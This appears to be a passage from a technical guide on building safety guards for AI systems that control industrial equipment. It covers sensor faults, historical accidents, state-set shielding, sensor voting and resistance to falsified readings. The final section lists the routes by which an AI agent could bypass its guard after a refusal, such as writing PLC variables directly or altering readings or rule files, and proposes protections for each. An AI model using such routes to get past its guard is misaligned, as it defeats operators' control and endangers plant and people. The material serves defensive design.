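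A value can also freeze while the sensor still works, if the program that copies its readings into the guard's memory crashes. The guard then keeps reading the last value, which looks no different from a current one. The guard can detect this if the sensor's own electronics raise a counter with every measurement, because the counter freezes along with the value. A second sensor doesn't help if its readings pass through the same program.

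Electrical interference or a splash can also produce a spurious pulse, such as a single reading of 97% in a tank that is 60% full. The usual remedy is to wait for several high readings in a row, but this delays the guard's response. If the wait adds half a second and the tank fills at 2% per second, the threshold for closing the inlet has to drop from 86% to 85%.

The guard can make a fourth kind of error without any sensor. It sends "close inlet", looks up the next state in its table, and records the tank as Ready. But the table only gives the state that should follow, and a jammed valve stays open. A valve position switch is better evidence than the record of the command, but if the switch is on the motor's shaft and the shaft has snapped, it reports "closed" while the valve is still open.

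A restart can also make the guard's state wrong, because the guard starts in Empty on the assumption that someone has checked. Suppose the controller loses power with the tank at 96% and restarts in Empty. The guard then blocks "open drain" but allows "open inlet", which has no level condition in that state because an empty tank always has room. Manual work can have the same effect without a restart. If a technician fills the tank through a hand-operated valve, no command passes through the guard, so its recorded state becomes outdated. After either event, the guard should stay in Fault until it has compared its state with the valve switches and the level reading.

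Extra sensors protect against most of these failures only if the sensors fail independently. Two level sensors on one power supply can drop to zero together, and a layer of foam can shift the readings of two sensors of the same type by the same amount. The matching readings then make the false value look more trustworthy than a single reading would.

### Four accidents

False states of these kinds have destroyed one spacecraft and probably a second, helped wreck a nuclear reactor, and killed hospital patients. None of the four cases involved modern AI.

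| Case | Signal | State inferred | Transition taken | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable) | Brief pulse from a leg sensor | Lander is on the ground | Engines off at 40 m | Clear the old pulse before using the sensor |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Motion sensor at its maximum | Lander is below ground level | Parachute released, engines off at 3.7 km | Reject an impossible altitude |
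| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Light showing a command to close | Relief valve is closed | Operators leave the leak open | Measure the valve's position |
| Therac-25, 1986 | Cursor on the last line of the screen | Settings are complete and consistent | Beam on | Compare the beam setting with the turntable |

### A touchdown signal in mid-air: Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It was not designed to transmit during descent, so there is no direct evidence of what happened. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, gives a premature engine shutdown as the probable cause. The review board had little doubt about this but could not rule out other failures.

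Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. JPL reconstructed the likely sequence from the software and from tests of the legs:

1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfold. The jolt makes at least one sensor signal contact for a few milliseconds.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two contact readings in a row, it sets a touchdown flag for that leg.
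3. The jolt passes and the sensor reads "no contact", but the flag stays set.
4. At 40 metres, the software checks whether any sensor is stuck on. This one isn't, so the software marks it as healthy.
5. The flag is set, the sensor is healthy and the lander is below 40 metres, so the software shuts down the engines.

The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. One line of code to clear the flag before each pair of readings would have prevented this. The team working on the next lander later added that line to its software.

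The two-reading rule was meant to filter out noise, but the pulses were too long for it. If a pulse of d milliseconds begins at a random moment between readings, the chance that it produces two contact readings is

(d − 10) / 10, for d between 10 and 20

A short enough pulse never sets a flag, and a long enough one always does. The pulses in tests typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. In two later tests of a sister lander under Mars-like conditions, the longest pulses lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so each test would have set at least one flag.

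Requiring more readings could also have delayed engine shutdown too long. A 33-millisecond pulse can cover four readings, so the software would have needed five, which take up to 50 milliseconds from first contact. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. Ignoring the sensors until the legs had stopped shaking was a better solution.

Having three sensors didn't help either. The software shut down the engines when any one of them signaled contact, so that a dead sensor could not prevent the shutdown. This made a missed touchdown less likely but a false detection more likely, because an error in any sensor was enough. The unfolding of the legs alone disturbed all three.

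The engineers had tested the software with a sensor that was permanently on, which it correctly ignored, but not with one that came on briefly. A leg test in 1998 might have exposed the error, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and nobody unfolded the legs again after correcting the wiring. The flaw was found only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines stop later in the run.

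### A negative altitude: Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. It transmitted data for most of its descent, which helped establish the sequence of events. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the findings of the agency's inquiry.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its motion sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag to show it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the guidance software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning constantly at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

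The software calculated altitude from the radar's distance r and the estimated tilt θ of the radar beam:

altitude = r × cos θ

The radar was working correctly, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). But multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the tilt gives a negative altitude when the tilt is above 90 degrees. With a tilt of 165 degrees, a true distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

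The calculated height was negative, and so below any positive limit, which led the software to release the parachute and fire the engines. The large negative height also satisfied the test for switching the engines off, which combined height and speed. The engines stopped after three seconds, at an altitude of about 3.7 kilometres, and the lander hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second. Both decisions relied on the same false altitude, although they looked like separate checks.

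The software had a consistency check that compared the radar with the motion sensor. The check correctly failed for more than five seconds. However, the designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and landing without the radar was impossible, so after a time limit the software used the radar data anyway. It never checked whether the orientation was wrong. A guard that detects a contradiction needs a response that works whichever reading is wrong.

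Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks. An altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. The estimated orientation was also impossible, because a radar pointing at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground.

The inquiry found that the flag stayed set far longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected. Nobody had measured the duration when the sensor was delivered. If it had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded. The cause of the violent swinging is less certain, although the board calculated that fluctuations in the parachute's open area alone could explain it.

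### A light that showed the command: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as designed. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

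The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The President's Commission notes that the light still did not show whether the valve was closed, and that it added to the confusion. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate substitute.

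The operators inferred that the valve was closed, with no automatic guard involved. Because of this and a misleadingly high water level in one part of the system, they reduced the emergency cooling. BTW Media lists several readings that contradicted the light, including a hot drain pipe, falling coolant pressure and rising radiation in the reactor building. The operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to shut a second valve and stop the leak, and much of the core melted.

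The failure of the valve and the meaning of the light are well established. It is less clear how much the light contributed to the accident, because the commission also blamed poor training and wrong decisions. A guard that records an inlet as closed because it sent "close inlet" works the same way as that light, but without an operator who might notice that the drain pipe is hot.

### Beam and turntable out of step: Therac-25

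The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, with a metal target between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The strong beam was therefore safe only when the turntable was in the X-ray position.

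In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved the cursor to the last line. The software then recorded the entry as complete and began to set the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. The operator moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the last line. Because of a programming error, the software checked for changes during only the first part of the eight seconds, so a fast operator could finish the correction without the software detecting it.

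Another part of the program positioned the turntable according to the corrected entry. This left the turntable set for electrons and the beam set for X-rays, and the software did not compare the two before the beam came on. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The machine then stopped with an error code and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator in the first accident pressed the key to continue and gave the patient a second overdose.

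The cause of the Tyler accidents is well established because the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault. The cause of an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, is less certain. The manufacturer suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position but could never reproduce the failure.

A later accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software did check the turntable there, but only when a variable was not zero. The program added one to the variable on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes. An older model, the Therac-20, had a software fault similar to the one in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses.

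### Falsified readings and blind trust

An attacker can cause the same false states on purpose. An accidental fault often produces an odd value, but an attacker can keep the value plausible. A range check that would have saved Schiaparelli would not catch a false but plausible level of 60%.

Dong, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery*, searched compiled PLC programs for places where a false input leads to unsafe behaviour. They call such a place a blind-trust vulnerability when the programmer left out a check because they assumed the input could never occur. The weakness is the same whether the input comes from an attacker or a broken sensor.

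The main example is a water tank with one sensor for a low level and one for a high level. The program stops the pump when the high sensor comes on and restarts it when the low sensor comes on. If the low sensor comes on by mistake when the tank is full, the program restarts the pump, even though the high sensor correctly indicates a full tank. Checking both sensors before restarting the pump prevents this and needs no extra hardware, because the program already reads both.

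Factories often have only the compiled program, without the source code, so Dong and colleagues wrote software that recovers the state machine from the compiled version:

1. It looks for the code that runs in every scan, which is usually a function inside an endless loop with many branches.
2. It identifies the variables that store the machine's state. These keep their values between scans, affect which branch the program takes, and are read in each scan before the program changes them.
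3. It runs the scan with unknowns in place of the sensor values and works out which values would lead to a new state. For example, it might find that a reading between −9000 and 4500 moves the program from state 4 to state 5.
4. It treats two conditions of the program's memory as one state if the state variables and outputs match, and repeats step 3 until no new states or transitions appear.
5. It compares the result with safety rules, such as "when the water level is high, the pump must be off", and prints the sequence of inputs that leads to any violation.

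The third and fourth steps keep the number of states manageable. The recovered machines were mostly accurate, although the one for an oven lacked one of its nine states. A user still has to list the memory locations that hold inputs and outputs, and if the list omits an input, the recovered machine will be incomplete.

The group examined 22 compiled programs, including controllers for a warehouse lift, a packaging line, a car wash and traffic lights. It found 23 violations of the safety rules and attributed 17 to blind trust. The other six were ordinary mistakes, such as switching on the wrong light. The warehouse lift's program stops it only when its measured position equals the target. If the readings skip past the target, the lift keeps going up. Testing for "equal or higher" would fix this.

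In a simulated rocket's abort system, one of two linked state machines kept carrying out abort actions after the other had left the abort state. The group also found three cases in software for drones and a rover. Two compiled versions of a drone program would start a flip at any altitude, and in a simulation the drone started one at three metres and crashed.

These totals need some care because the packaging program counts three times, once for each type of processor the group compiled it for. Ten of the 17 blind-trust cases concern time limits, such as a valve that stays open too long, and have little to do with false sensors. Several of the traffic-light programs also seem to be altered versions of one original, which passed every test. The programs were examples supplied with development tools or written to imitate real controllers. None came from a working plant, so the study shows that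 the method can find such weaknesses but not how common they are in industry. The software also doesn't yet read the proprietary formats of large manufacturers such as Siemens and Rockwell.

Dong and colleagues point out that systems which cross-check readings against a model of the process can miss an attacker's small manipulations that stay within the expected range. They also cite earlier research suggesting that several sensors are generally harder to manipulate than one. To deceive a guard that compares the level with the inflow and the valve positions, an attacker must falsify all of them consistently.

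### When the AI system and the guard read the same value

A guard can catch an AI system's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. When the mixing tank's only level sensor sticks at 60%, the AI system and the guard both read 60%, and "heater on" is an acceptable command at that level. Neither has malfunctioned, and a more capable AI system would probably send the same command.

Some illustrative numbers show how much protection this removes. Consider the occasions when the tank is nearly empty. Let a be the chance that the AI system sends "heater on" by its own mistake, despite a correct reading, and let r be the chance that a level sensor falsely shows enough liquid. Assume that the AI system always sends the command when the reading permits it. If it and the guard have separate sensors that fail independently, the chance that the heater comes on is about

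(a + r) × r

With one shared sensor, it is r. If a is 1% and r is 0.1%, it is about 1 in 91,000 with separate sensors and 1 in 1,000 with a shared sensor. The guard with the shared sensor is still worth having because it stops all the AI system's own mistakes in this example, but it stops none of the errors that come from the sensor.

The shared source can be hard to spot. The guard may read a number in the PLC's memory, while the AI system reads a written summary of the plant that another program produced from the same number. A log of the event would show a level of 60%, a command consistent with that level, and the guard's approval. An operator could mistake these for three separate pieces of evidence, although all three depend on the same number. Asking a second language model to review the command adds no new evidence about the level if its prompt contains the same 60%.

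Sharing a sensor also makes an attack easier. Someone who wants the heater to run in an empty tank would normally have to manipulate the AI system into sending the command and then get the command past the guard. With a shared sensor, one false reading does both, and the attacker doesn't have to give the AI system any malicious instructions.

Comparing several measurements, by voting or by estimating the state from all of them, can expose a false value before the AI system or the guard relies on it. Even without such a method, giving the guard a separate sensor also helps the operator notice a fault. If the AI system keeps requesting heat because its sensor reads 60%, and the guard keeps blocking the request because its own sensor reads 10%, the operator can tell that one of the sensors needs attention.

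## Deciding when the machine could be in several states

When one level sensor on the mixing tank reads 60% and another reads 10%, the guard can keep both levels as possibilities and check each command against both. This is safer than choosing one reading, which could be wrong.

### The state set

The state set, B, contains every machine state consistent with what the guard has observed so far. After each command and observation, the guard updates it in two steps:

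1. Predict: for every state in B, list each state the machine could now be in, including those it could reach through events that the guard would not notice.
2. Filter: delete every listed state that could not have produced the new observation.

If R(B, c) is the list from the prediction step after command c, and o is the new observation, the updated set is

B′ = { s ∈ R(B, c) : o is a possible observation in s }

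The cautious rule is to permit a command only if it is safe in every state in the set:

P(B) = { c ∈ C : c ∈ P(s) for every s in B }

Adding a state to B can therefore remove permitted commands but never add any.

The prediction step has to include the possibility that a command fails. If the model leaves out valve failures, "close drain" removes the open-drain states from B before any sensor has confirmed that the drain is closed, which repeats the mistake behind the valve light at Three Mile Island. The filter may also remove every state from B. In that case, no state in the model fits the readings, and the guard should enter Fault.

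### A drain switch that stops reporting

Suppose the AI system drains part of a batch and sends "close drain" at 60%. The switch that reports the drain's position fails at that moment. The valve has probably shut, but it may have jammed open, so the state set is {Ready, Draining}. The table below assumes the improved guard, which accepts commands that repeat the current condition.

| Command | In Ready | In Draining | Guard's answer |
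|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | Safe | Unsafe | Refuse |
| Heater off | No effect | No effect | Allow |
| Close drain | No effect | Safe | Allow |
| Open inlet | Safe | Not permitted | Refuse |

Refusing "heater on" will usually be unnecessary, because most valves shut when commanded to. The guard refuses because it can't rule out that the valve stayed open.

The guard can rule out that case by waiting. Suppose an open drain lowers the level by 1 percentage point per second, and each reading may be off by 1 point in either direction. With the inlet shut, five seconds of draining lowers the reading by at least 3 points, while measurement error alone can lower it by at most 2. So if the reading has fallen by 2 points or less after five seconds, the guard deletes Draining from the set and allows "heater on". A drain that is only slightly open could pass this test, so the engineer has to decide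 the smallest leak that matters and make the wait long enough to detect it.

### Measurement error and missing readings

For a continuous quantity, the set of possible states is a range. If the level sensor may be off by 1 percentage point, a reading of 60% means a level between 59% and 61%, and the guard has to use whichever end is worse for the command. The 86% threshold for closing the inlet at the faster inflow assumed an exact reading. With a 1-point error, the threshold drops to 85%, because a reading of 86% could mean a level of 87%, and the tank would then stop filling at 96%. For the same reason, "Heater on" needs a reading of at least 21%.

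The range also shows how long the guard can manage without a reading. Suppose the sensor goes silent after reading 60% during a fill at 2% per second. The level was at most 61% at the time of that reading. Another 7 points will flow in between the command to close and the valve's complete closure. The guard must therefore send "close inlet" within

(95 − 7 − 61) / 2 = 13.5 seconds

of that last measurement. Unlike the approval lifetimes of Shraga and colleagues, this deadline uses the fastest possible inflow, so only a pump faster than the one in the model can defeat it.

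### When no command is safe in every case

In the drain example, the guard could wait, but sometimes waiting is dangerous too. Suppose the mixing tank's emergency drain can lead to either of two dump vessels, A and B, one of which is full. After a power cut, the guard has no record of which one is full. The inlet then jams open during a fill.

If A is full, the guard should drain to B, and if B is full, it should drain to A. Each command is safe in one state but not the other. Once only immediate draining can prevent an overflow, waiting is also unsafe, as is any other command that leaves the level rising, so the permitted set is empty.

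The cautious rule does not prevent this, because "open inlet" looked safe in each state on its own. A guard that knew which state the machine was in would have had a way out in either case. This is the same mistake as opening the inlet at 94%. The guard should have refused to fill until someone had measured one of the dump vessels.

To find such traps in advance, the backward search has to run on sets of states instead of single states. A set is bad if no command keeps the machine safe in every state in the set, or if every command can lead to another bad set. This search takes much more work because six states can form 63 non-empty sets, and 20 states can form more than a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by assembling a shield from smaller ones.

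### Shields that plan over state sets

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, computed shields of this kind for learning agents. Their shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the resulting set of possible states still leaves a safe way to continue. They found that a shield that only avoids bad states may block every action, so they also require that the agent can still reach its goal, much like the nonblocking requirement for supervisors.

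The method needs only a list of the transitions that can happen, not their probabilities. If the rule is only to avoid bad states, the list may contain transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every one that does. If there is a goal to reach, the list has to be exact, because a transition that never happens could make an unreachable goal look reachable.

Carr and colleagues tested the shields in six small grid worlds. In one, a rover gets noisy information about its position and battery charge and must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. In another, the agent doesn't know exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it, and it can observe only whether it is standing on a trap or the exit. The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm, averaged over the six worlds. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and each episode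 could have at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly during training | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually during training | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are expected from the proof, because the shield's model had the right transitions. The results for the unshielded agents are more informative. Some of these agents received the current state set as an extra input, which helped them learn faster, but they still took unsafe actions. Listing the possible machine states in a language model's prompt might similarly improve its plans without removing the need for the guard.

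One of the worlds includes an action for gathering information. The agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot moves around. It can normally see only nearby squares, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one recorded run, the shield had ruled out moving south or east, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be. Watching the tank's level for five seconds has the same purpose. In both cases, the designer has to provide the action beforehand and make sure the machine has time for it.

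Computing each shield took a few minutes at most, but the worlds were small. Those whose sizes Carr and colleagues report include two with about 300 states and one with 4,232. A shield also doesn't guide the agent to its goal. In the world with the faster robot, an agent that picked its moves at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1% without it.

### Which states the sensors must separate

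Before building a guard, an engineer can check whether the planned sensors are good enough. Lin and Wonham supplied the test in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis explain in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (2018) that a specification is observable if the supervisor never has to disable a command after one history and enable it after another that looks the same to it. A supervisor that enforces a specification exactly exists if and only if the specification is controllable and observable.

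The guard therefore doesn't need to determine the exact state. A tank that is Ready at 50% permits the same commands as one that is Ready at 60%, so confusing the two does no harm. Ready and Draining require opposite decisions on "heater on", so if the drain switch fails, the guard needs another way to distinguish them, such as a flow meter on the drain pipe. Without one, the engineer has to use a stricter specification that forbids heating in both states. Taukoor and colleagues' proof about judges that receive only a command's text follows the same logic, with the text as the only observation.

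Diagnosability is a related property that concerns faults. An unobservable fault is diagnosable if the guard can detect every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of later events. The property was defined in 1995 by Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who worked with Johnson Controls on heating and ventilation systems. Their first example was a heating circuit with a pump, a valve, a boiler, a fan and a coil, but only two sensors, for flow and pump pressure. No sensor reported the valve's position, so software had to detect a stuck valve by comparing the readings with the controller's commands. The group also modelled sensor failures, because missing flow can mean a closed valve or a broken flow sensor.

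A fault is not diagnosable if the machine can run forever with the fault and produce the same observations as it would without the fault. The mixing tank's jammed float is an example as long as the tank stays in Ready. According to Lafortune and colleagues, software can search for pairs of histories that produce the same observations, one with the fault and one without, by running two copies of the model side by side, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the model's size.

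If the search finds such a pair, the engineer can add a sensor or change how the machine operates. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) proposed designing the controller and the diagnosis together, because designing them separately can make faults harder to detect. On the mixing tank, the guard could require a small test fill before each heating to expose a jammed float.

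Diagnosability means that a fault will be detected eventually, which may be too late for a guard. Without the test fill, the guard might not detect the jammed float until the next ordinary fill, after the heater has run in a nearly empty tank. The test therefore has to come before the command that depends on its result.

Late and lost messages also affect the set of possible states. If an operator has opened the drain but the message reporting it is still on its way, a guard designed for instant delivery will remove the machine's true state from the set. Lafortune and colleagues describe a method that assumes a maximum delay, counted in events, and a list of messages that may go missing, and keeps every state that is possible under those assumptions. They note that diagnosis can tolerate delays better than losses because it has no fixed deadline. A guard does have deadlines, so it must be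 designed to handle both.

### How likely is the open door?

A state set gives a very unlikely state the same weight as a likely one, so if the engineer includes every conceivable failure, the guard will refuse almost every command. The alternative is to estimate the chance that a command is unsafe and refuse it only if that chance exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a machine may start only when its safety door is closed. The door is open 2% of the time. Its sensor reads "closed" in 1% of the cases when the door is open and in 99% of the cases when it is closed. The chance that the door is open despite a reading of "closed" is then

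(0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02%. A guard that relies on the sensor gives one wrong permission in roughly 5,000 such readings.

This result depends heavily on the 2%, which is an average over the whole day. If the AI system sends "start" whenever a new part is in place, many of its commands will arrive just as a worker is loading a part through the open door. Suppose the door is open half the time when a command arrives. The calculation becomes

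(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

so one permission in 100 is wrong, nearly 50 times as many, although the sensor is exactly as good as before. The engineer needs to measure how often the door is open when commands arrive. Even that figure can change when someone installs a new planner.

A second reading may not help much either. If the sensor's errors were independent, two readings of "closed" in a row would reduce the risk to about one in 480,000. But if the errors happen because someone has taped down the switch, the second reading will be wrong whenever the first is, and the risk stays at about one in 5,000.

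### When a neural network does the sensing

Cameras make this harder because the software that interprets the images makes its own mistakes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network. It uses conformal prediction to make the network output a set of possible positions instead of a single one. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the true position, for example 95% of the time, and a collection of labelled images determines how large the sets must be. The shield then applies the cautious rule and allows a steering action only if it is safe for every position in the set.

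In the taxiing case study, this shield could make unsafe states less likely than a shield that relies on the network's single best guess. However, its guarantee covers only one decision at a time and assumes that the aircraft will know its position perfectly afterwards. It also requires that the labelled images and the images seen in use are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture of situations. A new steering policy that makes the aircraft drift to the edge of the taxiway more often changes that mixture, just as a new planner changes how often commands arrive with the door open.

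Scarbro and colleagues also prove how risk adds up over many steps, even with perfect perception. If a shield allows only actions with a risk of at most p, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 63%. The actual risk may be far lower, but the proof does not guarantee a lower figure.

The bound assumes that the agent never reaches a stuck state, where the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck machine could abort or hand over to manual control, and that designers should measure before deployment how often this happens. Another common design, which Könighofer and colleagues call a relative threshold, compares each action with the safest one available, so at least one action is always allowed. Scarbro and colleagues reject relative thresholds because the safest available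 action may still be very dangerous. When a machine gets stuck instead, the operator at least learns that something is wrong.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, handle changing situations by estimating the sensor's error rates separately for each true state. In the door example, this means measuring the 1% with the door open and the 99% with the door closed. A new planner changes how often the door is open, but not those two figures.

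The error rates are uncertain because they come from a limited number of tests. If the door sensor misreads once in 100 tests with the door open, the best estimate of its error rate is 1%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true rate is at the upper end and the door is open 2% of the time, the guard's wrong permissions rise from one in 5,000 to about one in 900. Scarbro and Mangal use such intervals throughout. Their shield keeps every set of probabilities that is consistent with the intervals and the observations so far, and it allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under all of them.

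They tested several versions on four simulated problems, including aircraft taxiing and balancing a pole on a cart, and report better safety than earlier methods. They argue that the shield of Carr and colleagues, which ignores probabilities, can be too restrictive to use. Their version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee. All versions assume that the designer knows exactly how the machine responds to each action. The intervals protect only against moderate changes in the error rates. If the engineers tested a camera on clear days, its error rate in fog may lie far outside the interval.

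### Voting among sensors

More sensors can make the state set smaller. In two-out-of-three voting, the guard accepts the value that at least two of three sensors report. If each of three door switches is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the vote is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that 5% of failures are shared, meaning that one cause, such as a damaged cable duct, makes all three switches wrong at once. Shared failures then contribute 0.05% and independent ones about 0.03%, so the vote is wrong about 0.08% of the time.

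Shared failures remain a problem even with better switches. If each switch were wrong only 0.1% of the time and 5% of failures were still shared, the vote would be wrong about 0.005% of the time, and shared failures would cause about 95% of those errors. The engineer would then gain more from using different kinds of switches on separate cables than from buying even better ones.

A more cautious guard could require all three switches to read "closed". The table compares the two rules, assuming that each switch errs equally often in both directions.

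| Rule for starting | Allows a start with the door open (independent failures) | Allows a start with the door open (5% of failures shared) | Refuses a start with the door closed (5% of failures shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch reads "closed" | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three read "closed" | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| All three read "closed" | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

Requiring all three looks about 300 times safer than voting if failures are independent. Most of that advantage disappears when a realistic share of failures have a common cause, and the guard then refuses a safe start about once in 35 attempts.

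For continuous readings, the guard can use the middle value from three sensors. If one level sensor fails, the middle value stays within the range of the two working sensors' readings, however wrong the failed sensor's reading is.

### When an attacker controls half the sensors

Attackers don't falsify readings at random, so sensor error rates are a poor guide to falsified readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many falsified sensors a controller can tolerate if the attacker can send any values. The controller can recover the true state despite q falsified sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors during the observation period.

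To see why, suppose that two states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. The attacker can falsify q of them to match the wrong state. The readings are then the same as if the wrong state were the true one and the attacker had falsified the other q, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart.

A controller with p sensors can correct for falsified ones only if they number fewer than p/2. That means at most one falsified sensor out of three or four, and at most two out of five. Observing for longer can raise the number it can correct, but only until it has taken as many measurements as the system has state variables.

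Only sensors that respond to a quantity help recover it when some readings are false. If a tank has three level sensors and seven thermometers, but the temperatures don't depend on the level, an attacker can make the level unrecoverable by falsifying only two of the level sensors.

The method also has practical limits. Fawzi and colleagues assume that linear equations describe the machine and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout the calculation. Their basic model leaves out measurement noise. Finding the smallest group of falsified sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation that gives the right answer only under stricter conditions.

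A guard doesn't always have to recover the true state, though. Suppose two of the tank's four level sensors read 60% and the other two read 10%, and the engineer has designed the guard to tolerate two falsified sensors. The guard keeps both levels in the state set, refuses "heater on" and allows "heater off". The attacker has stopped production but hasn't exposed the heating element. If the attacker falsifies a third sensor, so that three read 60%, the guard drops 10% from the set because a true level of 10% would mean three sensors were falsified, and it then allows "heater on" in a nearly empty tank.

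### What happens when a guard refuses too often

Needless refusals reduce production and may also lead operators to defeat the guard. Suppose an AI system sends 200 start commands per shift to the machine with three door switches, all with the door closed. With two-out-of-three voting, the guard refuses one command every six or seven shifts. If all three switches must agree, it refuses about six per shift. An operator who has to walk over and check a closed door six times a shift may well tape down a switch or bridge the guard.

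When the door is open, the stricter rule allows 0.05% of start commands, compared with 0.08% for voting. If operators bypass the stricter guard 5% of the time, and open-door commands are as common then as at other times, about 5% of those commands get through, more than 60 times as many as with voting. The stricter rule loses its advantage if operators bypass it for more than about eight seconds in an eight-hour shift. These figures are illustrative and operators vary, but a designer who ignores bypassing will probably choose too strict a rule.

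Könighofer and colleagues note that designers can trade safety against performance by changing a probabilistic shield's threshold. Loosening the threshold is the easiest way to reduce refusals, but other ways are often better. The guard can offer a check that resolves the uncertainty, such as the five-second wait for the drain. If the machine has a slower movement that is safe whether or not the door is open, the guard can permit that instead. An AI planner can wait for such checks, but people still have to put up with the delay.

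Some bypassing is legitimate, for example when a technician has to test a machine with a broken switch. An official override is better than taping the switch, but it should cover only one condition, expire automatically, require someone at the machine and be unavailable to the AI system. The guard should also record which sensor caused each refusal. If 40 of the last 50 refusals came from the same drain switch, the factory should replace the switch and keep the rule.

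## Keeping the guard independent of the AI system

A guard constrains only the commands that pass through it. If the installers left a second route to the equipment open, an AI system can bypass the guard without anyone intending it, unlike an operator who tapes down a switch. An engineer therefore has to find every other route from the AI system to the actuators and either close it or check the commands sent along it too.

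### Every route to the heater

On the mixing tank, a "heater on" command is meant to go from the AI system to the guard, then to a variable in the PLC's memory, and then to the switch that powers the heater. But the AI system's computer may also be able to reach the PLC directly, perhaps because a developer needed that connection for testing. If the PLC accepts writes from that computer, the AI system can set the variable itself, and the guard can't refuse or record the command. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that still has a batch to heat after a refusal may try another of its tools.

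Other routes carry no heater command at all. They change how the guard or the PLC treats one.

| What the AI system can write to | Possible effect on the mixing tank | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The PLC's command variables | "Heater on" takes effect unchecked | The PLC accepts commands only from the guard |
| The level reading | A written value of 60% makes the guard allow heating in an empty tank | The guard reads the sensor directly, or from memory closed to network users |
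| The guard's rule file | The minimum level for heating drops from 20% to zero | The guard loads only files that an engineer has signed |
| The PLC program | A new program ignores the guard | A key switch on the PLC blocks program changes |
| The reset | The tank leaves Fault before anyone has inspected it | A button at the machine, wired separately |
| Recipe or scheduling software | An altered recipe heats the tank at the wrong moment | Recipe commands pass through the same guard |

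The recipe route is easy to miss because the recipe software is a legitimate source of commands. Operators can also become a route if they type in whatever the AI system recommends. Their commands need the same state check, although an operator may have an override that the AI system lacks.

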